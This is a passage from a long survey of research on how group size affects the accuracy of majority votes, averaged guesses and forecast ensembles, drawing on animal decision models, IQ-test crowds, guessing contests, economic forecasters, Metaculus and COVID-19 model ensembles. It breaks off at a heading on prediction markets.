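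Suppose the private cue is right 65 per cent of the time, the shared cue is right half the time, and 60 per cent of a very large group uses the private cue. Then 39 per cent of the group votes correctly on the private cue, 21 per cent votes wrongly on it, and the other 40 per cent all vote with the shared cue. If the shared cue is right, 79 per cent of the votes are correct, and if it is wrong, only 39 per cent are. The group is therefore right exactly when the shared cue is right, which is half the time, although most members ignored that cue. The group can be right when the shared cue is wrong only if correct private votes make up more than half of all votes. If a share p of the group uses a private cue with reliability r, that requires p × r > 1/2, or p > 1/(2r). At a reliability of 65 per cent, more than about 77 per cent of the group would have to use the private cue.

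Once we know whether the shared cue is right, the votes are independent, so we can treat this as the committee problem. The shared cue is right half the time, which gives the easy questions (a = 0.79), and wrong the other half, which gives the hard ones (d = 0.39). One animal is right 59 per cent of the time, a group of five 61.7 per cent, a group of 51 about 53 per cent, and an unlimited group 50 per cent. Large groups would lose less accuracy if the shared cue were more reliable. Kao and Couzin found that with a poor shared cue, the best group size is far better than a huge group but only a little better than a lone animal, while with a very good one, it is far better than a lone animal but only a little better than a huge group.

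They also found that accuracy keeps rising with group size in 31 per cent of their model's possible combinations of cue reliability and voting habit. The share is 50 per cent if the animals always follow the more reliable cue, 18 per cent if they divide their votes in proportion to reliability, and zero if they choose a cue at random. In a second model, one cue becomes more or less reliable for everyone at once, as when turbulence disturbs a smell in water. Accuracy kept rising in a third of the cases there. In most of the others a lone animal did best, and moderate-sized groups rarely did. These percentages give equal weight to every setting of the model, so they are not estimates of how often animals or committees meet such conditions.

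### Groups split into subgroups

Many animal groups and organisations consist of smaller clusters. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) models groups in which each subgroup first takes a majority vote, then casts a single vote for its choice in a second majority vote among the subgroups. Minority votes inside a subgroup don't count in the second vote. Nine voters in three trios can therefore choose the right answer with only four correct votes, if two trios have two each, and they can choose the wrong answer even when five of the nine are right.

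Kao and Couzin measured the loss by effective group size, the number of people who would be as accurate as the divided group if they voted directly, without subgroups. For example, if nine independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time when they vote directly and 71.6 per cent when they vote in three trios. A direct vote would match the trios' accuracy with about 7.5 people, which is the effective group size. The measure resembles the equivalent number of independent judges, but it compares majority votes instead of averages.

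If votes are independent, dividing a group into subgroups always reduces accuracy, and when the subgroups are equal in size the loss is greatest with about √N of them. If a shared cue is making a large group less accurate, subgroups can help by reducing the group's effective size. Kao and Couzin's example uses the cues described above and a group of 51. The best arrangement had six single animals and a seventh subgroup of 45, which gave an effective size of 18.4. By the formula, accuracy rises from about 53 to 58 per cent. The subgroups therefore recover most of the accuracy lost to the group's size, but the group is still less accurate than one animal alone, at 59 per cent.

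Changing the threshold for a decision can work better than discarding votes. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* covers voters who are usually right when one state of the world holds and usually wrong when the other does. Suppose 20 per cent of patients are ill, and each doctor flags 40 per cent of the ill patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. One doctor is right 80 per cent of the time. A large panel that decides by majority clears everybody, so it is also right 80 per cent of the time but misses every ill patient. If the panel instead treats a patient as ill whenever a quarter of the doctors flag them, a large enough panel makes almost no mistakes. Adding doctors now helps, because the share who flag a patient tends to be above a quarter for ill patients and below it for healthy ones. Changing the threshold works only if the misleading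 cases share a correct answer, as ill patients do. It would not help with a general-knowledge quiz in which the trick questions have "yes" and "no" answers equally often.

### Votes on intelligence-test items

Intelligence tests are convenient for measuring these curves because every item has a known answer. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) used the answers of 138 British teenagers to Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of 60 visual puzzles with eight options each. They drew 300 random crowds at each size, took the most common answer to each puzzle, and scored the result as if one person had sat the test. The crowd's IQ rose quickly with size and nearly stopped rising at about 14 people, with a score of around 115, one standard deviation above the population average.

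That is earlier than the jury theorem would suggest. The average participant solved 36 of the 60 puzzles, or 60 per cent, and an IQ of 115 corresponds to roughly 42, or 70 per cent. If 60 per cent of people could solve each puzzle, a crowd of that size would have been right about 78 per cent of the time even with two options, and more often if the wrong votes were spread over seven wrong options. Its accuracy would also have kept rising as it grew. But the puzzles get harder as the test goes on, so a growing crowd soon solves nearly all the puzzles that most people tend to solve, and the most popular answer to the remaining puzzles is wrong.

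Bachrach and colleagues also split the sample by ability. Crowds of people with similar scores did much better than their best member. In the full sample, crowds did worse than their best member, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone exceptional. Among the 39 participants with IQs between 80 and 90, accuracy fell in the largest crowds. The researchers suggested that popular wrong answers to difficult puzzles were suppressing correct but unpopular ones, which is the mechanism Galesic describes.

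Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, show a similar curve. In an earlier study there, Kosinski and colleagues found that 12 people together scored higher than 99 per cent of the population, but they had few answers per puzzle and reused them to build the larger groups. Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, repeated the main part of that study with 8,093 answers from 221 workers, about 135 for each puzzle. They formed virtual groups of 1 to 24 by sampling answers puzzle by puzzle. One answer per puzzle gave an average IQ. Six gave an IQ one standard deviation above the mean, and further answers added progressively less. The uncertainty was wide, and the 90 per cent interval did not lie about one standard deviation or more above average until groups reached 20, when it ran from 114 to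 132.

Fifty of the workers had answered all 60 puzzles, so Vercammen and colleagues could compare groups with their own members. A group reliably beat its average member only once it had more than six people, and the researchers could not distinguish its score from its best member's at any size. Some of the flattening may come from the test. Vercammen and colleagues note that their version has fewer very hard items than the one Kosinski's group used, which could limit how high a crowd can score.

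### Classifiers as voters

Machine-learning systems often combine many models into an ensemble that decides by majority vote. In *When the crowd gets it wrong*, Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025) built such ensembles to see whether they would reproduce Kao and Couzin's result. They trained one pool of classifiers on different samples of data and another entirely on the same few examples, 50 in one experiment and 30 in the other. For each test case they drew up to 100 voters, taking each from the first, independent pool with a set probability and otherwise from the second.

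In some settings, accuracy did rise and then fall as the number of voters grew. Orzechowski and colleagues evaluated more than a dozen datasets but could replicate the effect only under narrow conditions. The classifiers had to learn slowly as their training data grew, and those trained on shared data usually had to make nearly identical predictions. The main results come from two datasets that met these requirements, an artificial pattern of circles and simulated mushrooms to be classed as edible or poisonous. When the researchers gave each of the shared-data classifiers some examples of its own, the peak faded and larger ensembles did best again. The experiment shows that the decline can occur in real learning systems, but not how common it is, because the datasets were chosen for displaying it.

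### How often larger crowds do worse

Adding voters often makes a majority vote less accurate on a single question. This happens whenever most people get the question wrong, and such questions turn up in every field Galesic examined. The effect of pooling also depended on the item in the experiments in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Pooling helped most on pairs that about 70 per cent of individuals got right. In one experiment, it gave worse results on pairs showing different people.

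There is much less evidence that accuracy falls over a whole set of questions. The only decline in the human data above comes from one subsample of 39 teenagers answering 60 puzzles, and the largest crowds drawn from it consist of nearly the same people every time. The averages for the four fields in Galesic's slides meet the conditions for a peak, but a curve without a peak could produce the same averages. In medicine, where the formula predicts a peak at seven, *Making better decisions in groups* reviews studies in which the majority verdict of independent doctors on skin and breast cancer was more accurate than the best single doctor. Those studies support voting over relying on one expert, but they are also consistent with a peak at seven, so they do not show whether a panel of thirty would be worse.

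Galesic limits the argument to decisions with a right answer that people can agree on afterwards. She does not extend it to national elections or referendums, where voters often want different things.

For someone choosing a committee's size without knowing how hard its questions will be, having too few voters can reduce accuracy more than having too many. If every question is one that 60 per cent of people get right, stopping at seven voters instead of 21 lowers accuracy from 83 per cent to 71. In the mixed example, going from seven voters to 21 lowers it from 70 per cent to 67. With 101 voters, the mixed committee falls to 61 per cent, 9 points below its best, while the uniform one reaches 98 per cent, 27 points more than with seven.

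## What guessing experiments find as the crowd grows

Researchers often write the expected squared error of an average of N guesses as the inverse-size model, error = a/N + b, where a is the error that averaging can remove and b is the error that remains however large the crowd. Both a and b must be estimated from experiments.

### Counting stars before and after practice

In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) estimated both numbers for a simple task. They showed 63 online workers a box of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. They grouped the workers into random crowds of ten and added the guesses to the average one at a time. They measured each error as a fraction of the true number, so a guess of 55 for 50 asterisks has an error of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. In a second experiment,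 62 other workers first did 12 practice rounds and learned the right answer after each one.

For beginners, a was 0.10 and b was 0.045. After practice, a was 0.024 and b was 0.003. Those values imply the following squared errors.

| Crowd size (N) | Beginners | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0.045 | 0.003 |

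The variable a is the variance of the guesses around the crowd's average, and b is the squared distance between that average and the truth. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 38 per cent for a lone beginner and 21 per cent for an unlimited crowd of beginners. One person who has practised typically misses by 16 per cent, so twelve rounds of feedback reduced the error more than adding any number of beginners could. Feedback corrected much of the bias that the beginners shared.

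Trained people gained less from a crowd than beginners did in absolute terms, 0.024 against 0.10. Fiechter and Kornell had suspected they would, because trained people's answers would be too alike. But averaging could remove 89 per cent of a trained person's squared error and only 69 per cent of a beginner's, because practice reduced the floor, the error that averaging cannot remove, proportionally more than it reduced the scatter. Both floors are extrapolated from crowds of ten or fewer, and the trained group's is less certain. For that group, the data favour a floor above zero over a floor of exactly zero by only about five to one.

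### Asking one person again

A single person can also guess several times and average the results. The casino contests, which visitors could enter more than once, are by far the largest test of this. Van Dolder and van den Assem had 1.2 million guesses from 2013 to 2015, made by roughly 160,000 players a year. They divided each guess by the truth, took the logarithm and squared it, so that guessing double and guessing half count as equally bad.

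About 60,000 players a year guessed at least twice. In 2013 their first guesses had an average squared error of 3.12, which corresponds to being wrong by a factor of nearly six. The error was 2.73 for their second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Results in the other years were similar. A second guess helps, but a guess from a different player helps far more. Averaging five guesses by one player was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.4 to 1.7 different players, and averaging ten matched 1.6 to 2.0 players. According to the fitted inverse-size curve, averaging an unlimited number would have matched 1.6 to 2.1 players.

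Each guess contains three errors: a bias that all players share, the player's own lasting tendency to guess high or low, and noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one player's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging different players' guesses also reduces the effect of personal tendencies. If the noise has variance σ² and the personal tendencies have variance τ², the average of unlimited guesses from one player is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² players. Players also improved with experience, so van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each player's guesses to remove that effect. The personal tendencies then had about twice the variance of the noise, so however often one player guesses, their average is no more accurate than that of single guesses from about 1.5 players.

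Averaging two guesses from the same player helped more when the player waited between them. Guesses entered at the same moment correlated at more than 0.8, while those made several weeks apart correlated at about 0.5. The gain from averaging rose from 16–18 per cent to about 30 per cent. The players chose their own timing, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. In van Dolder and van den Assem's model, one player is worth fewer than two players even with an unlimited delay between guesses.

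The star-counting results were similar. When the crowd consisted of one beginner's repeated guesses, Fiechter and Kornell estimated a floor of 0.09, close to the 0.095 that two different beginners reach. After practice, guessing repeatedly helped very little, because trained people gave nearly the same answer every time.

In *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking about 6,900 readers to guess the distance between Paris and Moscow, which is 2,486 km, and then to guess again. The first guesses were typically off by 918 km and the second by 967 km. Averaging a reader's two guesses gave an error of 916 km with the ordinary mean and 940 km with the geometric mean. Averaging the guesses of two different readers reduced the error to 714 km.

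### How soon the gains stop

In most of the guessing tasks that people have studied, ten judges are nearly as accurate as a much larger crowd. The best table for checking this is in Keck and Tang's (2020) *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*. They asked 3,695 online participants to estimate one person's weight from a photograph, with 40 photographs in all. One third were told to think carefully and ignore their first impressions, another third had seven seconds and were told to go with their gut, and the rest had no special instructions. Keck and Tang then drew 10,000 random crowds at each size, averaged each crowd's guesses and recorded how many pounds the average was off.

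| Crowd size (N) | Careful | Gut | No instructions | Half careful, half gut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 39.5 | 33.6 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 33.9 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 27.3 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

When judges had no instructions, going from one judge to thirty reduced the error by 4.7 lb. The second judge accounted for half of that reduction, the first five judges for 81 per cent and the first ten for 92 per cent, so the last twenty reduced the error by 0.4 lb. The total reduction was only about a seventh of a single judge's error, because people tended to misjudge the same photographs in the same direction.

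The gains lasted longer when Keck and Tang had 152 people date historical events. Without instructions, one judge was off by 186 years on average, 5 judges by 110, 10 by 94, 20 by 85 and 48 by 79. Keck and Tang describe the gains beyond 20 judges as very small, though going from 20 to 48 still cut the error by 7 per cent. In a third study, 98 people estimated the chances of each result in the 48 group matches of the 2018 football World Cup, and their estimates were compared with bookmakers' odds. One judge was off by 17.8 percentage points, 10 judges by 15.9 and 31 by 15.7.

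The results for dates and football differ because two judges' errors correlated at 0.16 on the dates and at 0.90 on the matches. By the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, a crowd of any size is worth at most about six independent judges on the dates and barely more than one on the football. Whether a rule such as "stop at ten" works therefore depends on what people are guessing.

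A crowd's answer can also settle early and still be inaccurate. Martynov (2020), in *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, collected 45 guesses of height and weight for each photograph, and the uncertainty around the average error became very small after about 30. But Martynov judged the errors themselves too large for any practical use, and more guesses would not have corrected them.

### Mixing two ways of thinking

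The last column of the weight table shows that mixing two kinds of judges can reduce the error below the limit for any number of similar judges. Each crowd in that column was half careful judges and half gut judges. Two people, one of each kind, were off by 24.8 lb, less than thirty careful judges (27.2 lb) or thirty gut judges (33.5 lb). A mixed crowd of thirty was off by 19.8 lb.

As a mixed crowd grows, its average settles halfway between the average of the careful judges and the average of the gut judges. If both averages are too high, or both too low, the halfway point is off by the average of their two errors, which here would be about 30 lb. The mixed crowd could get its error down to 20 lb only because, on many of the photographs, one kind of judge guessed too high and the other too low. Adding gut judges therefore made the careful crowd more accurate, even though the gut judges were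 individually 8 lb worse.

Keck and Tang found the same pattern in the other two studies. In the dates study, a mixed crowd of 48 was off by 52 years, compared with 82 for the gut judges and 88 for the careful ones. The errors of a careful judge and a gut judge were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03), while those of two careful judges had a correlation of 0.18. In the football study, errors had a correlation of 0.41 between the two kinds of judge and about 0.8 within each kind. The mixed crowd of 31 was 10.5 points from the odds, and the other crowds were 14 to 16 points away.

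The study used only 40 photographs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. For crowds of thirty, the 95 per cent interval for the gain over careful judges runs from 1 to 14 lb. Keck and Tang expect mixing to fail on tasks such as formal logic, where gut answers would be much worse. They did not observe how anyone was thinking, so the seven-second limit may have changed the answers in some other way.

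### Mean, median and geometric mean

How the guesses are combined affects both how fast the error falls and where it levels off. Guesses of large numbers have a long upper tail, and their logarithms follow something like a bell curve. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) had 812 people each guess the number of objects in one of five jars, which held between 54 and 27,852 objects. The mean was too high for four of the five jars, and the median was too low for four of the five. Most people underestimated, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean above the true number.

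If the logarithms of the guesses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median guess is exp(μ) and the mean guess is exp(μ + σ²/2). For example, if a jar holds 1,000 objects, the median guess is 800 and σ is 1, the mean guess is about 1,319. The geometric mean, like the median, approaches 800 as the crowd grows.

| Crowd size (N) | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
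| 1 | 1,758 | 1,758 |
| 5 | 836 | 432 |
| 10 | 633 | 316 |
| 100 | 363 | 212 |
| No limit | 319 | 200 |

With five people, the geometric mean gets 85 per cent of the way to its lowest error, but the mean gets only 64 per cent of the way to its own. The mean improves more slowly because a single huge guess can distort it badly in a small crowd. When guesses are skewed, the number of people that looks sufficient on a curve therefore depends on which average the curve shows.

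In the casino data, the geometric mean of the guesses missed by 19 to 86 per cent, and the ordinary mean by 346 to 911 per cent. On the logarithmic scale that van Dolder and van den Assem used, the geometric mean's squared error was about 0.04, 0.14 and 0.39 in the three contests, and adding more guesses would not remove this error. A single guess had a squared error of about 3, so averaging could remove nearly all of the error in the first two contests, and a crowd of ten would remove most of it.

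But the geometric mean is not always the better choice. It can never exceed the ordinary mean, so if the ordinary mean is already too low, the geometric mean is at least as far off. This happened with the candy jar and the book in Nobre and Fontanari's experiments.

Whether the geometric mean or the median works better depends on the tails of the distribution. When the logarithms of the guesses follow a bell curve, the geometric mean finds their centre with fewer people. *Crowd control* (2020), which reviews such distributions, favours the median because the logarithms usually have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Its data also show that the median guess regularly underestimates the truth. The logarithm of the median guess is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true number, so the median guess is about 500 for 1,000 objects and about 250,000 for a million.

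Statisticians can correct a bias this regular. Kao and colleagues used their jars to estimate the error in the mean and median at each size, then adjusted for it. Their three corrected measures came closer to the truth than the standard ones in 58 to 78 per cent of simulated comparisons. The advantage was weaker when they resampled real guesses, where the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard measures. Calibrating the method also took more than 800 guesses about similar jars, which few people asking a new question will have.

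### Questions with a best crowd size

Some guessing curves appear to turn upwards, with a small crowd doing best. In the candy jar experiment, crowds of five had the best chance of landing within 5 per cent of the truth, but the typical error kept falling as crowds grew. The percentages below are for crowds drawn from each pool of students, and come from the mean and spread of the guesses that Nobre and Fontanari report for their three tasks.

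| Crowd size (N) | Candies | Paper strip | Book pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 16% | 38% |
| 5 | 22% | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 18% | 4% | 29% |
| 60 | 17% | 2% | 29% |

The same 139 students judged the strip and the book, so the difference between those columns comes from the task. Everyone has used a ruler, and three students in ten guessed the strip's length to within 5 per cent on their own. The typical error falls on all three tasks as the crowd grows, but the chance of a near hit drops sharply in large crowds for the candies and the book. For the candies, it is less than 1 per cent at forty people on the curve that Nobre and Fontanari fitted.

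The best crowd size here results from the 5 per cent limit. The whole pool's answer for the candies was 16.5 per cent too low, so with a 20 per cent limit a large enough crowd would nearly always succeed. A small crowd is worth choosing when only a near hit counts, as in a contest with one prize, but a larger crowd is better when every extra unit of error matters, as in ordering stock. Nobre and Fontanari conclude that crowds have a reputation for accuracy because people retell the successes, such as the ox, and forget results like the book's.

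A long upper tail can produce a best crowd size in another way. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) proves that, as a crowd grows, its typical average moves from the median guess up to the mean guess. In the example of the 1,000 objects, the typical average starts at 800 with one person, passes the truth at two or three people and then climbs towards 1,319. Whenever the truth lies between the median and the mean, the typical average is about right for some small crowd, but large crowds reliably guess too high. The expected squared error still falls as the crowd grows, because small crowds occasionally produce a wildly high average.

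In the Moscow survey, Alexander combined guesses with the geometric mean. The typical error was 714 km for pairs and 243 km for crowds of 100, but the crowd of all 6,900 readers did worse than the typical crowd of 100. He attributed this to chance, since there is only one such crowd, and left that crowd out when he fitted the curve 1/error = 2.34 + 1.8 ln N, where N is the crowd size and the error is a share of the true distance.

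Shared bias is at least as likely an explanation, because Alexander also averaged the errors with the geometric mean, which gives great weight to small errors. Suppose the whole survey's answer is 300 km too long, and one crowd of 100 misses by 100 km and another by 500. Their ordinary average error is 300 km, but their geometric average is 224. Smaller crowds can then look better than the full one just because their answers scatter. Alexander's curve has no lower limit on error, so it implies that a big enough crowd would be exactly right. He notes that he assumed this and did not test it, and that a distorted map could leave everyone off by the same amount. Nobody can tell from a single question whether the error would keep shrinking to zero.

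### Typed numbers and sliders

The number of people a crowd needs also depends on how they enter their answers. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,805 people in Japan for two experiments. People estimated how many dots were in each of nine pictures in one experiment, and answered eleven factual questions, such as the height of Mont Blanc, in the other. In each experiment, about 130 people typed a number, and six groups of similar size marked a point on some version of a scale. People who typed chose round numbers, such as 200 or 300 dots, for more than half of the questions, while those who used a scale rarely did.

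Honda and colleagues then averaged random groups of 2 to 50 answers, 5,000 times for each size, and fitted a curve to the share of the error that averaging removed:

share removed = A(1 − 1/(1 + Bn))

Here n is the group size, A is the largest share of the error that any group could remove, and B sets how quickly the error falls, since a group of 1/B people removes half of A. Typed answers had the lowest B for all nine dot pictures and for eight of the eleven factual questions. No format had a consistently higher A. Typed answers ended up the most accurate on some questions and the least accurate on others, depending on whether the popular round number was near the truth. On a picture of 183 dots, pairs of typists did as badly as pairs from the worst scale group, but typists overtook the best scale group once the groups had more than 20 members.

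Honda and colleagues attribute the slow start to a lack of diversity, because typed answers pile up on a few values. But typed answers were also more spread out, with the largest standard deviation on eight of the nine pictures and ten of the eleven factual questions. People who answer only in hundreds use fewer different numbers, but the numbers are further apart. Greater spread means more individual error, and a small group cannot average much of that away. Under either explanation, a scale helps when asking a handful of colleagues and matters little with fifty.

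### From one question to a thousand

Most of these curves come from one jar, one distance or a few dozen items, and the error at which they level off differs enormously. Simoiu and colleagues collected the widest sample, with 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from the dates of paintings to the prices of goods on Amazon, and about 510,000 responses from 1,707 people. They did not vary the crowd's size, but more than 100 people answered each question under each condition, and most curves have flattened by that size. The crowd's average error on the numerical questions was 22 per cent, so Galton's 1 per cent is a poor guide to what a crowd of a hundred will usually achieve.

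Crowd size offered less protection when participants saw earlier answers before giving their own. When people saw the crowd's running answer and the first three responses happened to be poor, the crowd did not recover, even though about a hundred more people followed. Later participants stayed close to the number on the screen, so they added little new information. Crowds that saw only the three latest answers, or the three most confident ones, recovered from bad starts.

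A crowd's advantage over its members grows over a series of questions. On a single numerical question the crowd ranked at the 66th percentile of its members, but over the 20 questions in a subject it ranked at the 86th. Individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was seldom far off. Its rank rose 32 points for retail prices, which nobody guessed reliably well, but only 13 points for the populations of countries, because some people consistently knew those well and the crowd could not match them.

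## How many forecasters a forecast needs

An unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once, which doesn't happen to people guessing the contents of a jar. Economists who predicted second-quarter growth in early February 2020 did not foresee the lockdowns, and the average of a thousand such predictions would have missed by about as much as a single prediction. In the error formula, this kind of error is in the part that a larger crowd cannot reduce.

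### Economists

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has asked economists every quarter since 1968 to predict how the American economy will do. About 40 people answer each time. Diebold and colleagues used its growth and inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2023 to draw what they call crowd size signature plots. Each curve shows how squared error changes with the size of a randomly drawn crowd of economists. The error is divided by that of a single forecaster, so every curve starts at 1.

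The curves drop steeply up to five forecasters and are nearly flat after ten. They are based on error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, for forecasts one to four quarters ahead. At one quarter ahead, even an unlimited crowd would therefore reduce a single economist's expected squared error by only 20 per cent for growth and 42 per cent for inflation. The table converts those estimates into typical errors, in percentage points of the annual rate.

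| Crowd size (N) | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.95 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 1.51 |
| 40 | 3.87 | 1.47 |
| No limit | 3.86 | 1.46 |

Diebold and colleagues conclude that averaging helps inflation forecasts much more than growth forecasts. That is true in proportion, but the largest possible gain is about 0.45 points for both, because growth is much harder to predict. They link the difference in correlation to economists' methods. Simple extrapolation is hard to beat for growth, so most growth forecasts are similar, whereas economists use several competing models for inflation.

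These curves describe the average crowd of each size, but a particular small crowd can be much worse. Among ten economists who answered every survey from 2010 to 2019, the least accurate on inflation had an error variance about three times the median. For growth, the highest variance was only 24 per cent above the median. Diebold and colleagues also simulated 40 equally skilled forecasters whose errors correlated at 0.5, and the best and worst groups of the same size still had very different errors. They warn that a flat average curve does not prove a survey has too many respondents, though they suggest fewer may be adequate.

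In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari reach a much more sceptical conclusion from the same survey. They treated each prediction of each of 20 indicators as a separate contest, which gave 15,455 contests with an average of 35 participants. The crowd's error averaged 20 per cent of the true value, compared with 22 per cent for a participant picked at random and 31 per cent for a standard statistical method that extrapolates from the indicator's past values. The best participant in each contest missed by an average of 15 per cent, but nobody could have known beforehand who that would be. The median beat every participant in 2.6 per cent of contests and the mean in 1.5 per cent. Like Nobre and Fontanari, they attribute the reputation of crowds to selective attention.

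The two groups' results are more alike than their conclusions. A fall from 22 to 20 per cent is a reduction of about a tenth, as is the fall in the typical growth error from 4.31 points for one economist to 3.87 for forty. The percentages need care, though, because a few contests pull the average error far above the usual one. The crowd came within 5 per cent of the truth in 58 per cent of contests, but in about 3 per cent it was off by more than the true value itself, probably because some indicators were close to zero. One recession also affects many indicators at once, so the 15,455 contests provide less independent evidence than 15,455 separate events would.

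In an earlier study of the survey, Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared the economists with artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters. The artificial crowds beat most of their members in practically every forecast, while the real crowds had only a moderate advantage over theirs. Shared surprises are enough to produce this gap. When the same event surprises all the economists, they miss in the same direction, and for that forecast the shared error acts exactly like a bias, even if none of them has a lasting tendency to guess high or low.

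### Metaculus: popular questions and easy questions

On the website Metaculus, volunteers estimate the probability of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Charles Dillon's *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares yes-or-no questions that attracted different numbers of forecasters. It scores each community prediction a quarter of the way through the question's life, before most of the decisive news had arrived. The table merges the paper's ten size groups into five.

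| Forecasters on the question | Questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2–15 | 44 | 0.189 |
| 16–31 | 173 | 0.183 |
| 32–63 | 350 | 0.169 |
| 64–90 | 144 | 0.172 |
| 91–181 | 114 | 0.137 |

Dillon's fitted line falls by 0.012 each time the number of forecasters doubles, or by 0.048 from 8 forecasters to 128. That is about the difference between a reliable forecast of 73 per cent and one of 82 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from −0.026 to 0.002, so the data are also consistent with no improvement. The question counts add up to 825, but Dillon describes a sample of 626, so the individual rows deserve some caution.

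The larger problem is that forecasters choose their questions. Suppose crowd size had no effect, but 100 people answered each easy question and 20 answered each hard one. If the easy questions scored 0.05 and the hard ones 0.20, the 80 extra forecasters would appear on the plot to have cut the score by 0.15. The bias could also go the other way, if topical questions are unusually hard or attract people who know little about them. Several of the most popular questions in Dillon's sample were about the 2020 US elections, COVID-19 and milestones in AI, but their popularity alone does not show which way the bias runs.

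Dillon therefore also followed individual questions as their crowds grew. For 163 questions, the average score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. For the 30 questions that eventually had more than 90 forecasters, it was 0.198 with eight, 0.193 with 32 and 0.173 with 90. Following the same questions avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones, but the larger crowds include later forecasters, who may have read more news. Dillon concluded that he would trust a prediction from 10 people about as much as one from 30.

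He also checked for herding, since Metaculus rewards people with points and forecasters can earn some by copying the current median. If copying became more common as the crowd grew, the middle half of the forecasts would bunch together, but its width stayed at 21 or 22 percentage points from 4 forecasters to 32. Later forecasters were also still changing the median, which moved by 7 points on average between the sixteenth forecaster and the thirty-second.

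A better design compares random crowds of different sizes on the same questions. One such analysis takes Metaculus questions that at least 150 people forecast in the first quarter of the question's life and draws 5,000 random crowds of each size from those people. The average Brier score keeps improving as the crowds grow, even past 100 forecasters, although the size of the improvement depends heavily on which questions the analyst includes. The spread in scores among crowds of the same size falls sharply up to about 30 forecasters and changes little after that.

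Easy questions cannot distort this curve, because every crowd size is scored on the same questions, but the timing of forecasts can. Suppose half of a question's forecasters said 50 per cent before some piece of news, the other half said 80 per cent after it, and the event happened. A forecaster picked at random has an expected Brier score of 0.145. A large crowd that weights both halves equally forecasts 65 per cent and scores 0.12, and one that gives newer forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, scores better still. Outdated forecasts will sometimes make up a large majority of a crowd of five, but almost never of a crowd of a hundred. Part of the apparent benefit of size therefore comes from more reliably including forecasts made after the news.

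A second bias works in the opposite direction. Metaculus forecasters can see earlier predictions before making their own, so five people drawn from a crowd of 150 may have used information from the other 145. Those five would then look more accurate than five people working alone, and the curve would look too flat. Neither design predicts what happens when a site recruits a different kind of person, for example by advertising a question on social media.

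### Models of epidemics

Public health agencies face the same question about statistical models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions of cases and deaths from independent modelling teams, up to four weeks ahead. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used the predictions for five countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The researchers combined the available models in every possible way, leaving out those with too many missing weeks, and took the median of each combination. Their score rewards a predicted range for being narrow and for containing the eventual number.

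Accuracy usually improved most between two and four models, then levelled off or rose slowly. Gains lasted longer in a few cases, such as forecasts of deaths in Poland. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat a naive forecast that carried the last week's figure forward. The accuracy curves for the median zigzag because the median is a single model's forecast when the number of models is odd and the average of the middle two when it is even. Curves for the mean were smoother but otherwise similar.

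Similar work in the United States measured how adding models affects both average accuracy and reliability. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of 15 to 23 models for each of five series covering influenza and COVID-19. For hospital admissions with influenza, going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2 per cent but reduced the spread of scores among the middle half of the ensembles by 56.5 per cent. An organiser who accepts whichever teams volunteer gets one combination, not the average of all of them, so extra models reduce the risk of ending up with a poor one.

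Some of that shrinkage occurs only because larger ensembles drawn from one pool share more members. But Becker and colleagues point out that the spread also fell among small ensembles, where some combinations still had no models in common.

Becker and colleagues found that ensembles mixing types of model, such as simulations of transmission and purely statistical extrapolations, performed about as well as ensembles of a single type. This seems to conflict with Keck and Tang's results for crowds that mixed careful and intuitive judges. But the pool in the European study contained no near-copies or very poor models, and only a few single-type ensembles were available for comparison. Knowing a model's type also doesn't help much in predicting the direction of its errors. Becker and colleagues recommend collecting about four to six models and taking their plain median, because favouring the recent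 best performers gave no consistent improvement.

### Traders in a prediction market

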